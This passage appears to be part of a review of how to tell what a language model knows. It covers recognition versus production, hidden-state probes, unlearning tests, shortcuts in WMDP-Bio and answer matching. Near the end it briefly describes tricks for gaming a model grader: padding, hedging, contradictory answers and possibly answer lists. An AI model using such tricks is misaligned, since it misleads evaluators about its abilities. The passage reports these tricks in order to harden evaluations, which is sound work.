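When Zou and colleagues supplied the correct intermediate answers, the combination's image score rose 22 points to 84%. GPT-4.1 had been wrong in only 9% of cases, so correcting its mistakes can explain at most 9 of those points. The rest probably came from clearer instructions about what to draw. In the remaining 16% of cases, either the image was still wrong or the judge mistakenly marked it wrong. The judge, an open model, agreed fairly well with people on images, with a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and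 1 is perfect.

### Teaching one side and testing the other

Researchers can test shared knowledge more directly by teaching a model something in one format and checking whether it appears in the other. Wang and colleagues did this with Bagel, OmniGen2 and Show-o. They taught the models about 100 obscure things that the models could neither name nor draw. They also swapped the names of about 50 pairs of common objects, so that a model had to call a microwave oven a rice cooker, for example.

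For the swapped names, training on either naming or drawing had little effect on the other. New facts transferred somewhat more, but still to a limited extent. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' two abilities rely on largely separate knowledge.

The swaps are a demanding test because the model has to replace a well-established association. Even when only text is involved, language models tend to keep accepting old answers after an update. Training Bagel on one ability alone destroyed the other, so the researchers mixed in standard training data for both. This makes its results harder to interpret, because that data may have reinforced the original names. For new facts, the researchers also scored drawings by their similarity to reference images but marked text answers right or wrong, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

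Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found more transfer with a cleaner design in *Where a New Concept Must Enter*. They gave 56 computer-generated objects invented names and taught Bagel the names through either drawing alone or naming alone. After learning to name the objects, Bagel drew the right one 36% of the time, compared with 4% before training and 65% after direct training in drawing. After learning to draw them, it picked the right name from four options 52% of the time, up from 24%.

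But learning to draw the objects didn't help Bagel produce their names. Qiu and colleagues showed it a picture without any options and compared the probabilities it gave to eight names. Bagel ranked the right name highest 14% of the time, the same as before training and close to the 12.5% expected by chance. When it had learned through naming instead, the figure was 94%. A multiple-choice test alone would have missed that drawing practice taught Bagel to recognize the names but not to produce them.

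Transfer also depended on which weights the researchers trained. Training only the attention weights, which move information between tokens, gave 98% accuracy at picking names but only 8% at drawing. Training only the feed-forward weights, which process each token separately, gave 99% at picking names and 34% at drawing. Both sets of weights were in the part of Bagel that the two abilities share, so even shared weights can store a name in a way that is useful for only one ability.

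In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested 350 invented facts that appeared only in pictures. For example, a training prompt asked for an image of the jersey of someone called Arvenbrock, and only the picture showed the jersey's number, 10. SenseNova-U1, a model released in 2026, later drew the right number for 88% of the jerseys and other objects, but never stated it correctly in text.

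| Model | Right in images | Right in text |
|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 31% | 9% |
| GLM-Omni | 54% | 15% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61% | 20% |
| Random guessing | – | 16% |

Across all seven kinds of fact, only SenseNova-U1 beat random guessing on the text questions, and by a small margin. The comparison favors images because the drawing test reused prompts from training, while the text questions were new. A model could pass the drawing test by reproducing a picture from training, without having learned a fact about Arvenbrock that it could use elsewhere.

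The researchers then taught the models to answer text questions about half of the invented people and objects, and tested them on the other half. This improved the average text scores of Bagel and SenseNova-U1 but lowered GLM-Omni's. The gains were mostly in facts about shape and size. On questions about numbers, the models got 72% right for the half they had studied in text, but none right for the other half. Training on text questions alone worked less well on average than training on examples in which the model drew the object, looked at the picture and then answered.

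## What a failure to produce an answer shows

SenseNova-U1 drew most of the invented jersey numbers correctly but never stated one in text. A tester who asked only text questions would have concluded that it had learned none of them. A model that fails to give an answer may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but not show it. The difference matters most when developers want a model not to know something, because they may take a wrong answer as a sign that it doesn't.

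### Competence and performance

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the linguists' distinction between competence (knowledge) and performance (behavior) to comparisons of people and machines. Native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday" even though they know the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin may really lack the knowledge.

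Psychologists try to distinguish such cases by removing a suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies who drop toys may not understand gravity, or they may just have poor control of their hands. Researchers found that babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that babies expect unsupported objects to fall.

The same method can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds. So researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but not the grammar, so his vocal tract was probably not the main obstacle.

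The opposing view is that nobody should credit a model with an ability that never shows in use. People who use a model get only its answers, so information that never affects those answers is useless to them. Defenders of a model may also blame each new failure on another obstacle. The example of Nim suggests that they should name the obstacle in advance and give up the claim if removing it makes no difference.

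Calderon and colleagues take a middle position by separating the facts a model has stored from those it can recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages in their study and 99.5% from the most visited fifth. Without reasoning first, it could recall 63% of the stored facts from the least visited pages and 85% from the most visited. Their test for recall was stricter than their test for storage, which exaggerates the gap between the two, but a leading model's failure to state an obscure fact is still weak evidence that it never learned the fact.

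### Knowledge inside the model

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) looked for knowledge in models' internal activity. As a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states and uses them to calculate the probability of each possible next token. The paper says that a model has hidden knowledge if its hidden states distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than its output probabilities do.

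They measure knowledge by giving every candidate answer a score and comparing each right answer with each wrong one:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

Random ranking gives a K of 0.5 on average, and a K of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. The method works with any score, so it can be used to compare output probabilities and hidden states directly.

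One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" both count as right, and four other candidates are wrong, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The table shows scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Candidate | Probability of producing it | Probability of accepting it | Score from hidden states |
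|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

In the first column of scores, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so three of the eight pairs are in the right order. In the second, "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" scores higher than two. Ties don't count, so K is 5/8. The hidden states put all eight pairs in the right order, but K measures only the order. Even the best answer scored below 0.5, so a verifier that used these scores with a cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected all six candidates, including the two correct ones.

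The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each produced 1,000 answers to every question, and another model graded them. When a model hadn't produced the reference answer, the researchers added it to its answers. This happened for 64% of the questions.

A trained linear classifier, often called a probe, scored the hidden states. It multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is right.

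The classifier beat every output-based score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average relative advantage over the best output-based score was 40%, equivalent to raising K from 0.60 to 0.84. The advantage was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Among the output-based scores, the probability of accepting an answer always did better than the probability of producing it, so the models recognized answers better than they produced them even when measured by their output probabilities.

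For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share fell to 7.2% under a stricter definition that also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%. Chance can't explain this, because the published counts imply that questions about spouses had more than 200 candidate answers on average.

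However, the classifier uses the model's hidden states after the model has processed both the question and a proposed answer, so it is a kind of recognition test. The result doesn't show that the answer was present in the model's activity before the researchers supplied it. The proposed answer, "Volvo Buses", may itself have been the cue the model needed.

The practical gains were also small unless the researchers supplied the reference answer. Choosing the answer that the classifier scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers made sure the reference answer was among the candidates.

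### Could the classifier supply the knowledge?

A classifier trained on labeled answers might learn something that the model hasn't learned or doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, notes that a successful classifier shows that information is present, but not that the model depends on it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also distinguishes available information from information that affects the output.

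Gekhman and colleagues trained the classifier on 2,000 other questions and removed overlapping facts, so it could not have memorized the test answers. They used only training questions that the model had answered correctly, and gave the classifier one right and one wrong answer to each. This made it harder for the classifier to succeed just by detecting whether the model knew the topic. Halving the training data made little difference.

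These precautions don't rule out clues in the wording. Every right answer in the training data matched the wording in the researchers' dataset. The wrong ones came from sampling at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common and can produce odd text. The classifier may therefore have learned to prefer answers that look like dataset entries, which would favor the reference answers added for the test, since they came from the dataset.

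*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a common check, which is to train a second classifier on shuffled or random labels and subtract its score from the first classifier's. For Gekhman and colleagues' study, a classifier given only the text of the answers would be a more direct check.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that most "hidden knowledge" is already in the output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A classifier on its hidden states ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. Ranking the conclusions by how strongly the model preferred "yes" to "no" did so 89% of the time. The model favored "yes" for every conclusion, but usually more strongly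 for valid ones.

Moving the cutoff between yes and no raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and adding four worked examples to the prompt was equally effective. The classifier's advantage over the output probabilities was only 0.008 for the largest model tested, with 8 billion parameters.

This is a good objection to studies that compare a classifier with a model's yes/no answers. But it doesn't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because they also ranked the output probabilities, and moving a cutoff doesn't change a ranking. Another finding, from Villuri and colleagues, may be more relevant. One model ranked the conclusions almost exactly backwards when it had to answer with arbitrary letters. Gekhman and colleagues had models reply "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, which may have lowered the output-based scores. The two studies also tested different abilities,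 since Villuri and colleagues supplied the premises, while Gekhman and colleagues required models to recall facts.

Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, to test the worry about wording. Ten features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did, or better. The models' wrong conclusions were often fragments, which are easy to spot. Short names contain fewer such clues, so the problem may be smaller for Gekhman and colleagues.

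In another task, models had to follow an ant's moves on a grid and judge whether a proposed final position was right. The position alone gave no clue. On longer paths, the classifier scored only 0.58, close to the 0.50 expected by chance, despite having 1,600 labeled examples. So a linear classifier doesn't detect knowledge in every task.

### Training that makes rare answers common

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, avoided the problems of classifiers by using reinforcement learning to change how models answer. They rewarded the models for correct answers to factual questions. The models answered without reasoning first, and any test question about a fact that appeared in training was removed. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, accuracy rose from 30% to 46% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21% to 34% for Qwen2.5 7B.

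The training even fixed 6% to 13% of failures in which the right answer had not appeared in 128 attempts. The original models could usually produce those answers when given 256 attempts, so the answers were rare rather than absent. For example, an answer with a 1% probability per attempt has a 28% chance of not appearing in 128 attempts. Some successes in 256 attempts may have been lucky guesses, though.

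On SimpleQA, a set of harder questions, accuracy stayed at about 4% to 5%. The models may not have known those facts, or may have produced them too rarely for the rewards to have any effect.

### Models that seem to have forgotten

Developers sometimes try to remove knowledge from a trained model, a process called unlearning. Free-response tests can make unlearning look more complete than it is. Davidson and colleagues found that after models are trained on other material, they can still verify facts they no longer state.

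In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich trained a model to forget the Harry Potter books. They gave it prompts such as "Harry Potter studies" and checked whether it continued with details from the books. Its familiarity score, based on these continuations, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The researchers recognized the limits of such tests and released the model so others could try to recover the knowledge.

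*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) reports that classifiers could extract the knowledge from the unlearned model's internal activity about as well as from the original model's. It also argues that the familiarity test may have favored this unlearning method. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) describes a similar problem with other methods, where right answers can reappear in a model's middle layers. It also reports that rephrased versions of a forgotten answer can keep a probability of up to 17%, so training a model not to say one phrase doesn't necessarily remove the fact.

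Brief retraining is another way to look for remaining knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others. When unlearning had left other abilities largely intact, this recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on knowledge from the models' initial training, for every unlearning method they tried.

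*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that retraining can itself teach a model the facts that were supposedly hidden in it, so it is important to test on facts that were not used in the retraining.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out texts related to biological threats before training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, so the models never learned that material. The models' scores stayed low through as many as 10,000 steps of retraining on relevant scientific text. If a model that was made to forget the material regains its scores after much less retraining, it probably still had the knowledge.

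The same comparison can also count against hidden knowledge. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Some got a "forgotten" question wrong at first but right every time the options were reordered. In one setting, this happened on 13% of the questions for unlearned models and 26% for a retrained comparison model. In another, the figures were 23% and 17%. A few right answers after unlearning are therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge unless they are more common than in a model that never learned the material.

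Unlearning doesn't always damage production most. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models made more errors on true/false questions about removed claims than on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions. Error rates were much lower on questions that the unlearning hadn't used, so it had mostly stopped the models from correctly answering the particular questions it did use.

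### Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge

Multiple-choice tests can err in the other direction and make a model seem to know more than it does. Many developers use WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option biology questions, as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models given the options without the questions scored between 50% and 55%.

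All three models guessed the right option on 405 of the 1,273 questions. O'Brien and colleagues treated these as answerable by shortcuts and scored them separately. They also used probability scoring on 1,076 questions that make sense without the options.

| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Other questions | Probability scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on unfiltered text | 53% | 73% | 43% | 36% |
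| Trained on strongly filtered text | 40% | 49% | 35% | about chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 89% | 65% | 46% |

Chance accuracy is 25% in every column. After correcting for guessing, the unfiltered model scores 0.37 on all questions, 0.24 without the shortcut questions and 0.15 under probability scoring. A tester could therefore more than double the model's apparent knowledge by choosing a different format.

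The lower figures may understate what the models know. Some options are recognizable as true statements about biology, so choosing them without seeing the question can still require knowledge. Filtering biology texts out of the training data lowered accuracy by 24 points on the shortcut questions and by only 9 on the others. If length and similar clues had explained all the success on shortcut questions, filtering should have had much less effect on them. Probability scoring can also understate knowledge by penalizing unusual wordings.

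The filtered models might have scored badly because they were less used to multiple-choice questions, the kind of obstacle Firestone describes. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model extra training on the format. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them remained.

A wrong choice in a multiple-choice test is also ambiguous. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) describes two unlearning methods that led a model to choose the same wrong option. Both would count as equally successful on a multiple-choice test, but according to the paper, models that make the same choice can behave differently in open answers.

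Even a real lack of knowledge is a limited safeguard. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. So a low score without such a passage doesn't show that a model would be useless to someone who can supply the material or give it a search tool.

The table lists the main results a tester might see and how far each one supports a conclusion about what a model knows.

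| Result | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| States the right answer | The model can recall the fact from that prompt | A lucky guess or a hint in the question |
| Fails to state it | The model can't reliably recall it from that prompt | A poor cue, too few attempts, a refusal or strict marking |
| Selects the right option | The model can tell it from those distractors | Guessing, elimination or a clue such as length |
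| Selects a wrong option | The model can't reliably tell the two apart in that format | Confusion over the option letters or a flawed question |
| Accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones | The model can tell them apart | Wrong answers that are too easy to reject |
| Accepts or rejects everything | The model's verdicts are uninformative | A badly placed cutoff that hides a good ranking |
| Gives the right answer the highest probability | The model favors it over those alternatives | A more common wording or weak alternatives |
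| Gives a wrong answer a higher probability | The model is more likely to produce the wrong answer | An unusual wording of the right one |
| A classifier on hidden states succeeds | The information is present once the model has seen the answer | Clues in the wording, or information that the model doesn't use |
| A classifier on hidden states fails | That classifier can't find the information | The wrong layer or too simple a classifier |
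| Brief retraining restores the answers | Unlearning left the knowledge in place | Retraining taught the facts again |
| Long retraining doesn't restore them | The knowledge is probably absent | A poor choice of retraining data or method |

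## Designing evaluations that test both abilities

Multiple-choice tests often contain clues to the right answer, such as the length of the options. These clues give away many answers on the hazardous biology test WMDP-Bio. Free-response tests have weaknesses too, mostly in the grading, so a tester comparing recognition with production has to control for both kinds of problem.

### What the options give away

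In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on items it had not trained on. The last column corrects its scores for guessing.

| Test | Chance | Accuracy without the question | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
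| GoldenSwag (endings for short passages) | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |

MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten, using GPT-4 Turbo to write new distractors. This lowered models' scores, but it also made the right option easier to spot without reading the question. In one chemistry item, the right answer is "0" and every other option has a unit after the number. In a biology item, the right answer is a much longer list than the others.

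These scores measure how much information the options contain, not how much of it a model uses in an ordinary test. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues call the trained model's accuracy a lower bound on the share of items that can be solved without the question, but it includes some lucky guesses.

Choosing the right option without seeing the question also doesn't always mean that a model has exploited a flaw. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options and examined the written reasoning of some of the models. GPT-5 scored 56% on grade-school science questions this way. Models sometimes relied on superficial clues, as when one picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but they often tried to work out the missing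 question. On the science questions, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time when they chose the right option, compared with 9% when they chose a wrong one.

Working out the question from the answer choices takes real knowledge, so it may do little harm in a test of what a model knows. But it inflates an estimate of what the model could say unaided, because a free-response question doesn't come with four choices that hint at the topic.

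*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) later audited 12 tests and counted an item as having a shortcut only if models solved it from the options alone while guessing the wrong question. This criterion reduced the share of items counted as having shortcuts in the original TruthfulQA from 83% to 6%. But the audit also found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, so the models may have remembered some questions instead of inferring them.

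The researchers who ran the audit think badly written items are a more serious problem than shortcuts. They had models check each item against 19 rules that educators use, and the models' verdicts agreed only moderately with people's. By this measure, the share of items with an implausible distractor rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one right option rose from 10% to 22%. In one MMLU-Pro item about how an atomic number changes, the options include both "zero", the official answer, and "does not change". When the researchers dropped all items that broke at least two rules, some of the ten models they ranked moved by up to two places, more than when they dropped the same number of items at random.

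Multiple-choice options help reasoning models most. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) gave 27 models the same questions with and without options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they could see the options before reasoning. Guessing explains only part of this, since a model that can answer 60% of four-option questions unaided would gain 10 points by guessing the rest. However, the program that marked the free responses may have rejected some correct answers that were worded unexpectedly.

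Multiple choice was a good guide to free-response performance when models had to reason before seeing the options. This method works only if the model can't start reasoning again once the options appear, which rules out many current models. Replacing the right answer with "none of the above" on some questions also reduced the advantage of seeing the options, but making the distractors harder did not reliably do so.

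### Grading free responses by answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, which removes the options from multiple-choice questions. The model answers in its own words, and a second model, the matcher, receives the question, the response and a reference answer and decides whether the two answers agree. This requires less knowledge than judging the response without a reference answer, because the matcher often only has to recognize a paraphrase or convert a unit.

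They first tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems where a program can check the final answer. To measure how well each grading method agreed with the program, they used Scott's π:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If the graders mark an average share m of the answers as correct, P_e is m² + (1 − m)². Two graders who each mark half the answers as correct would agree on 50% by chance, so if they agree on 90%, π is 0.80. The formula for π has the same form as the correction for guessing.

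| How Qwen2.5-7B was graded on MATH | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Verification of each option separately | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Probability scoring of the options | 0.07 |

DeepSeek-V3 graded the same responses with and without the reference, so the difference between 0.98 and 0.72 is good evidence that a reference helps. The comparison with multiple choice is less fair, because the matchers graded the same responses that the program had checked, whereas Qwen2.5-7B had to answer again for multiple choice. A model that solves a problem in half its attempts will often get a different result on a second attempt, even in the same format. A second set of free responses would have shown how much of the disagreement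 came from this random variation. It can't explain all of the disagreement, because in 85% of the cases where the results differed, the model was right in multiple choice and wrong in free response, and random variation would not be so one-sided.

For questions answered in ordinary language, two of the researchers graded about 800 responses each to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two researchers agreed with each other. Judges without a reference did worse, and in more than 80% of their errors, the strongest of these judges accepted a wrong answer.

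Switching to answer matching changed the rankings of 17 models. On MMLU-Pro, a version of Llama 70B that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model dropped considerably in rank, as did Llama 4 Scout on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, possibly because their developers optimized them for conversation. Some of these changes were statistically significant, but the GPQA comparison used only 126 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points. Scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20%, and the best of these models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, scored 60%. A test that looks nearly solved in multiple-choice form may therefore still be useful in free-response form.

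Answer matching requires questions that make sense without the options and have one right answer, and only 493 of the 800 MMLU-Pro questions in the study met both conditions. The filtering removed many questions about law, history and psychology, so the remaining test was more about science and mathematics. Matching is also unsuitable for translations and summaries, which can be good in many different ways. In some tasks, matching is harder than checking the answer directly. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, a direct check only has to find the loop, which is easy. Matching has to determine whether the drawn network has the same structure as a reference network, which can be very hard when the networks are large.

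Some researchers have adopted the method. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) uses the free-response versions of both tests, and a 2025 paper on when reasoning models can stop thinking uses the instructions that Chandak and colleagues wrote for matchers. But multiple choice remains common. The developer's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) grades MMLU-Pro by option letter. *On-Policy Self-Training* (October 2026) compares the probabilities of the options to score models that answer MMLU and GPQA Diamond without reasoning.

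### How far to trust a model as a grader

In the study by Chandak and colleagues, the human graders and the matchers used the same reference answers, so agreement between them can't reveal a reference that is wrong or incomplete. The same is true of *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), where Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 400 short answers. The model agreed with two people about as well as they agreed with each other, and it showed no sign of favoring its own answers.

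In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people look up the facts instead. A judge given only the reference answers and limited to right-or-wrong verdicts rejected about 20% of correct answers and accepted about 3% of wrong ones, mainly because the references were incomplete or out of date. In a pilot study, exact text matching rejected 42% of correct answers. Feng and colleagues built a grader that also searches Wikipedia, using only the question as the query so that the answer can't influence the evidence. This reduced the average error rate on correct answers to 8% but raised the rate on wrong ones to 7%.

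Developers might also train models to game the matcher. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) tested three simple tricks: padding an answer, hedging when unsure, and giving the right answer followed by a contradictory one. These generally lowered scores, except with the smallest matcher, Gemma 2 2B, which marked every response in some groups right. Right-or-wrong verdicts were harder to game than partial credit, though the researchers counted even the smallest rise in a partial-credit score as a success.

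These results are reassuring only about crude tricks. In the published example of hedging, the model vaguely describes how some wavelengths change, which unsurprisingly scores worse than a definite answer. A response that lists several definite answers may score better. The instructions from Chandak and colleagues allow a response to contain "additional possible correct answers", which could lead a matcher to pass such a list. A tester can prevent this by requiring one final answer and grading only that.

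Longer answers are harder to grade reliably. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh, 2026) tested 171 combinations of models and settings on a computer vision exam worth 35 marks. The best combination was off by 1.64 marks on average, while two human graders differed by 2.61. But a short instruction to be a "strict grader" raised the average error to at least 8 marks for 14 of the 17 open models, and three of them stopped grading altogether. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), changes in writing style had little effect on the marks that two models gave for mathematics but a large effect on their marks for essays.

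A tester should therefore have people grade a sample of the responses, as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends. At least some of them should check the facts without seeing the reference answer. Graders who have only the information the matcher used may well repeat its mistakes.

### Why recognition tests are still useful

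The usual argument for multiple choice is that a program can grade it, but this saves less money than one might expect. Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more overall, because models wrote longer responses when they had options, often solving the problem first and then trying to reconcile their result with the list. Programs can also misgrade answers. In *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, the graders at first marked some right choices wrong because the model had ignored the required format.

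A better argument for multiple choice is that nobody can persuade a program that only checks letters to accept a wrong answer. Chandak and colleagues themselves suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer matching, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that excels only with a matcher. Options can also make a question precise. A law question, for example, may have several defensible answers until the options show which distinction the examiner has in mind.

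Many real tasks consist of judging, such as checking a claim, reviewing a program or grading an exam. A free-response test would measure the wrong ability for these tasks. Raman and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that multiple-choice questions made up only 7.2% of the tasks in a collection of ChatGPT conversations. That figure probably understates how often people rely on recognition, because they can ask a model to judge something without giving it a list of options.

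Recognition tests can also detect knowledge that free-response tests miss. For example, Davidson and colleagues' models could still verify invented facts that they could rarely produce.

### Building a paired test

Testers should first decide what use the score is meant to predict. The International Network, made up of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define their purpose before choosing a test and to consider whether the question format reflects the intended use. Free-response questions are a better match for a chatbot that answers patients' questions, while verification tasks better suit software that checks doctors' notes. For that software, the most important figure may be the share of errors it misses.

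To compare the two abilities, the tester needs the same questions in multiple-choice and free-response formats. A question such as "Which of the following is a mammal?" has to be rewritten, because without options it has thousands of right answers. The model should answer each version in a new conversation, so that it can't use the options in its free response. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) shows that this is practical. Six models answered 150 questions about the news in both formats, and the advantage of multiple choice ranged from about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro to 22% for GPT-4o mini.

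A model's score can depend on how it has to respond, even when the questions are identical. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) reports that models do much worse at choosing how a text continues when they answer with a letter than when the tester compares the probabilities of the continuations. But *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (Cho et al., 2026) found that superficial features of the options can distort these probabilities, and correcting for how common each wording is doesn't always help. Running each format several times also shows how often a model changes its answer when the question and format stay the same.

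Evaluators should set the rules for writing distractors before any model takes the test. Distractors should resemble the right answer in length, style and units, and evaluators should check that none of them is also correct. Giving models the options without the question is a useful control. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger describe an item about heat-producing reactions in which the right answer, a car engine, was the only option not found in a kitchen. When they replaced it with a gas stove, Gemini 2.5 Pro could no longer pick the right answer without the question.

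For verification, the simplest design is to ask the model about each item twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. The model gets credit for an item only if it accepts the right answer and rejects the wrong one. A model that accepts every answer gets no credit, and one that accepts or rejects by coin flip gets credit for about 25% of the items.

Some of the false proposals should be the model's own wrong answers from the free-response test, since it would have to catch these mistakes to correct itself. But using them gives each model a different test, so it is better to report these results separately and compare models on a common set of false proposals.

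Finally, evaluations should report each model's result on each item in each format. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50% when it verified every option separately and about 52% on free response. Yet the π of 0.43 implies that the model got more than a quarter of the problems right in one format and wrong in the other.

Item-level results also help estimate uncertainty. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on a particular set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. People usually want to know the second, which is less certain.

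### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 200 questions in free response and in four-option selection, with these results:

| | Right in free response | Wrong in free response |
|---|---|---|
| Right in selection | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong in selection | 6 | 54 |

The model's raw scores are 70% for selection and 48% for free response. It failed to produce 104 of the answers. On those same questions in the selection test, it got 50 right, compared with the 26 or so expected from blind guessing.

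The extra 24 are not quite the number it recognized, because a model that recognizes some answers has fewer left to guess. Let x be the number of answers that it recognizes but can't produce. It gets all of these right, plus a quarter of the remaining 104 − x:

x + (104 − x) / 4 = 50

This gives x = 32. If the 104 items are a random sample of the questions the model can't answer in free response, the true number could be anywhere from about 19 to 45, so the model probably recognizes some answers it can't produce.

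Corrected for guessing, the two scores are 0.60 and 0.48, a difference of 24 items. This is less than 32 because the 6 items that the model got right only in free response reduce the difference. If an evaluation published only the averages, readers would not see this offset.

Those 6 items are about 6% of the answers the model produced. A distractor may have misled the model on items it would otherwise have answered correctly. The results could also be accidents, such as a free response that was right by luck, a wrong response that the grader accepted, or a question with a second right option. The tester should read all 6 items and run them again. If the pattern recurs on sound items, the model can produce some answers that it doesn't reliably select. Six items are too few to show that it generally produces more than it understands.

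A single item can greatly affect an evaluation's results. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six medical cases in both multiple choice and free response. Of the 42 pairs of verdicts, 2 showed a pass in both formats, 6 only in multiple choice, 10 only in free response, and 24 in neither. *ClinEdge* concludes that neither format is systematically easier. But 6 of the 10 passes only in free response came from one case about a patient's neck. All seven models passed that case in free response, and only one passed it in multiple choice. Without it, the counts would be 6 only in multiple choice and 4 only in free response. It would be worth checking that case's answer options before drawing conclusions about the models. The study also needed repeated runs, since some verdicts might have changed between runs in the same format.

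The following table shows how common design flaws can lead to false conclusions, using the 200-question example where it applies.

| Design flaw | False conclusion | Possible effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing raw scores | Recognition is far ahead of production | The gap looks like 22 points instead of 12 |
| Distractors that are easy to rule out | The model recognizes answers it can't state | If it can rule out one per item, the 32 should be 23; if two, zero |
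| Incomplete reference answers | The model can't state answers that it recognizes | If the grader rejects a fifth of right responses, the 32 should be about 10 |
| A grader that accepts wrong responses | The model states answers that it can't recognize | Eight such mistakes could account for the 6 items |
| Distractors that are also correct | The model states answers that it can't recognize | Twelve such items could account for the 6 |
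| Different questions in the two formats | One ability is stronger than the other | The difference may come from the questions |
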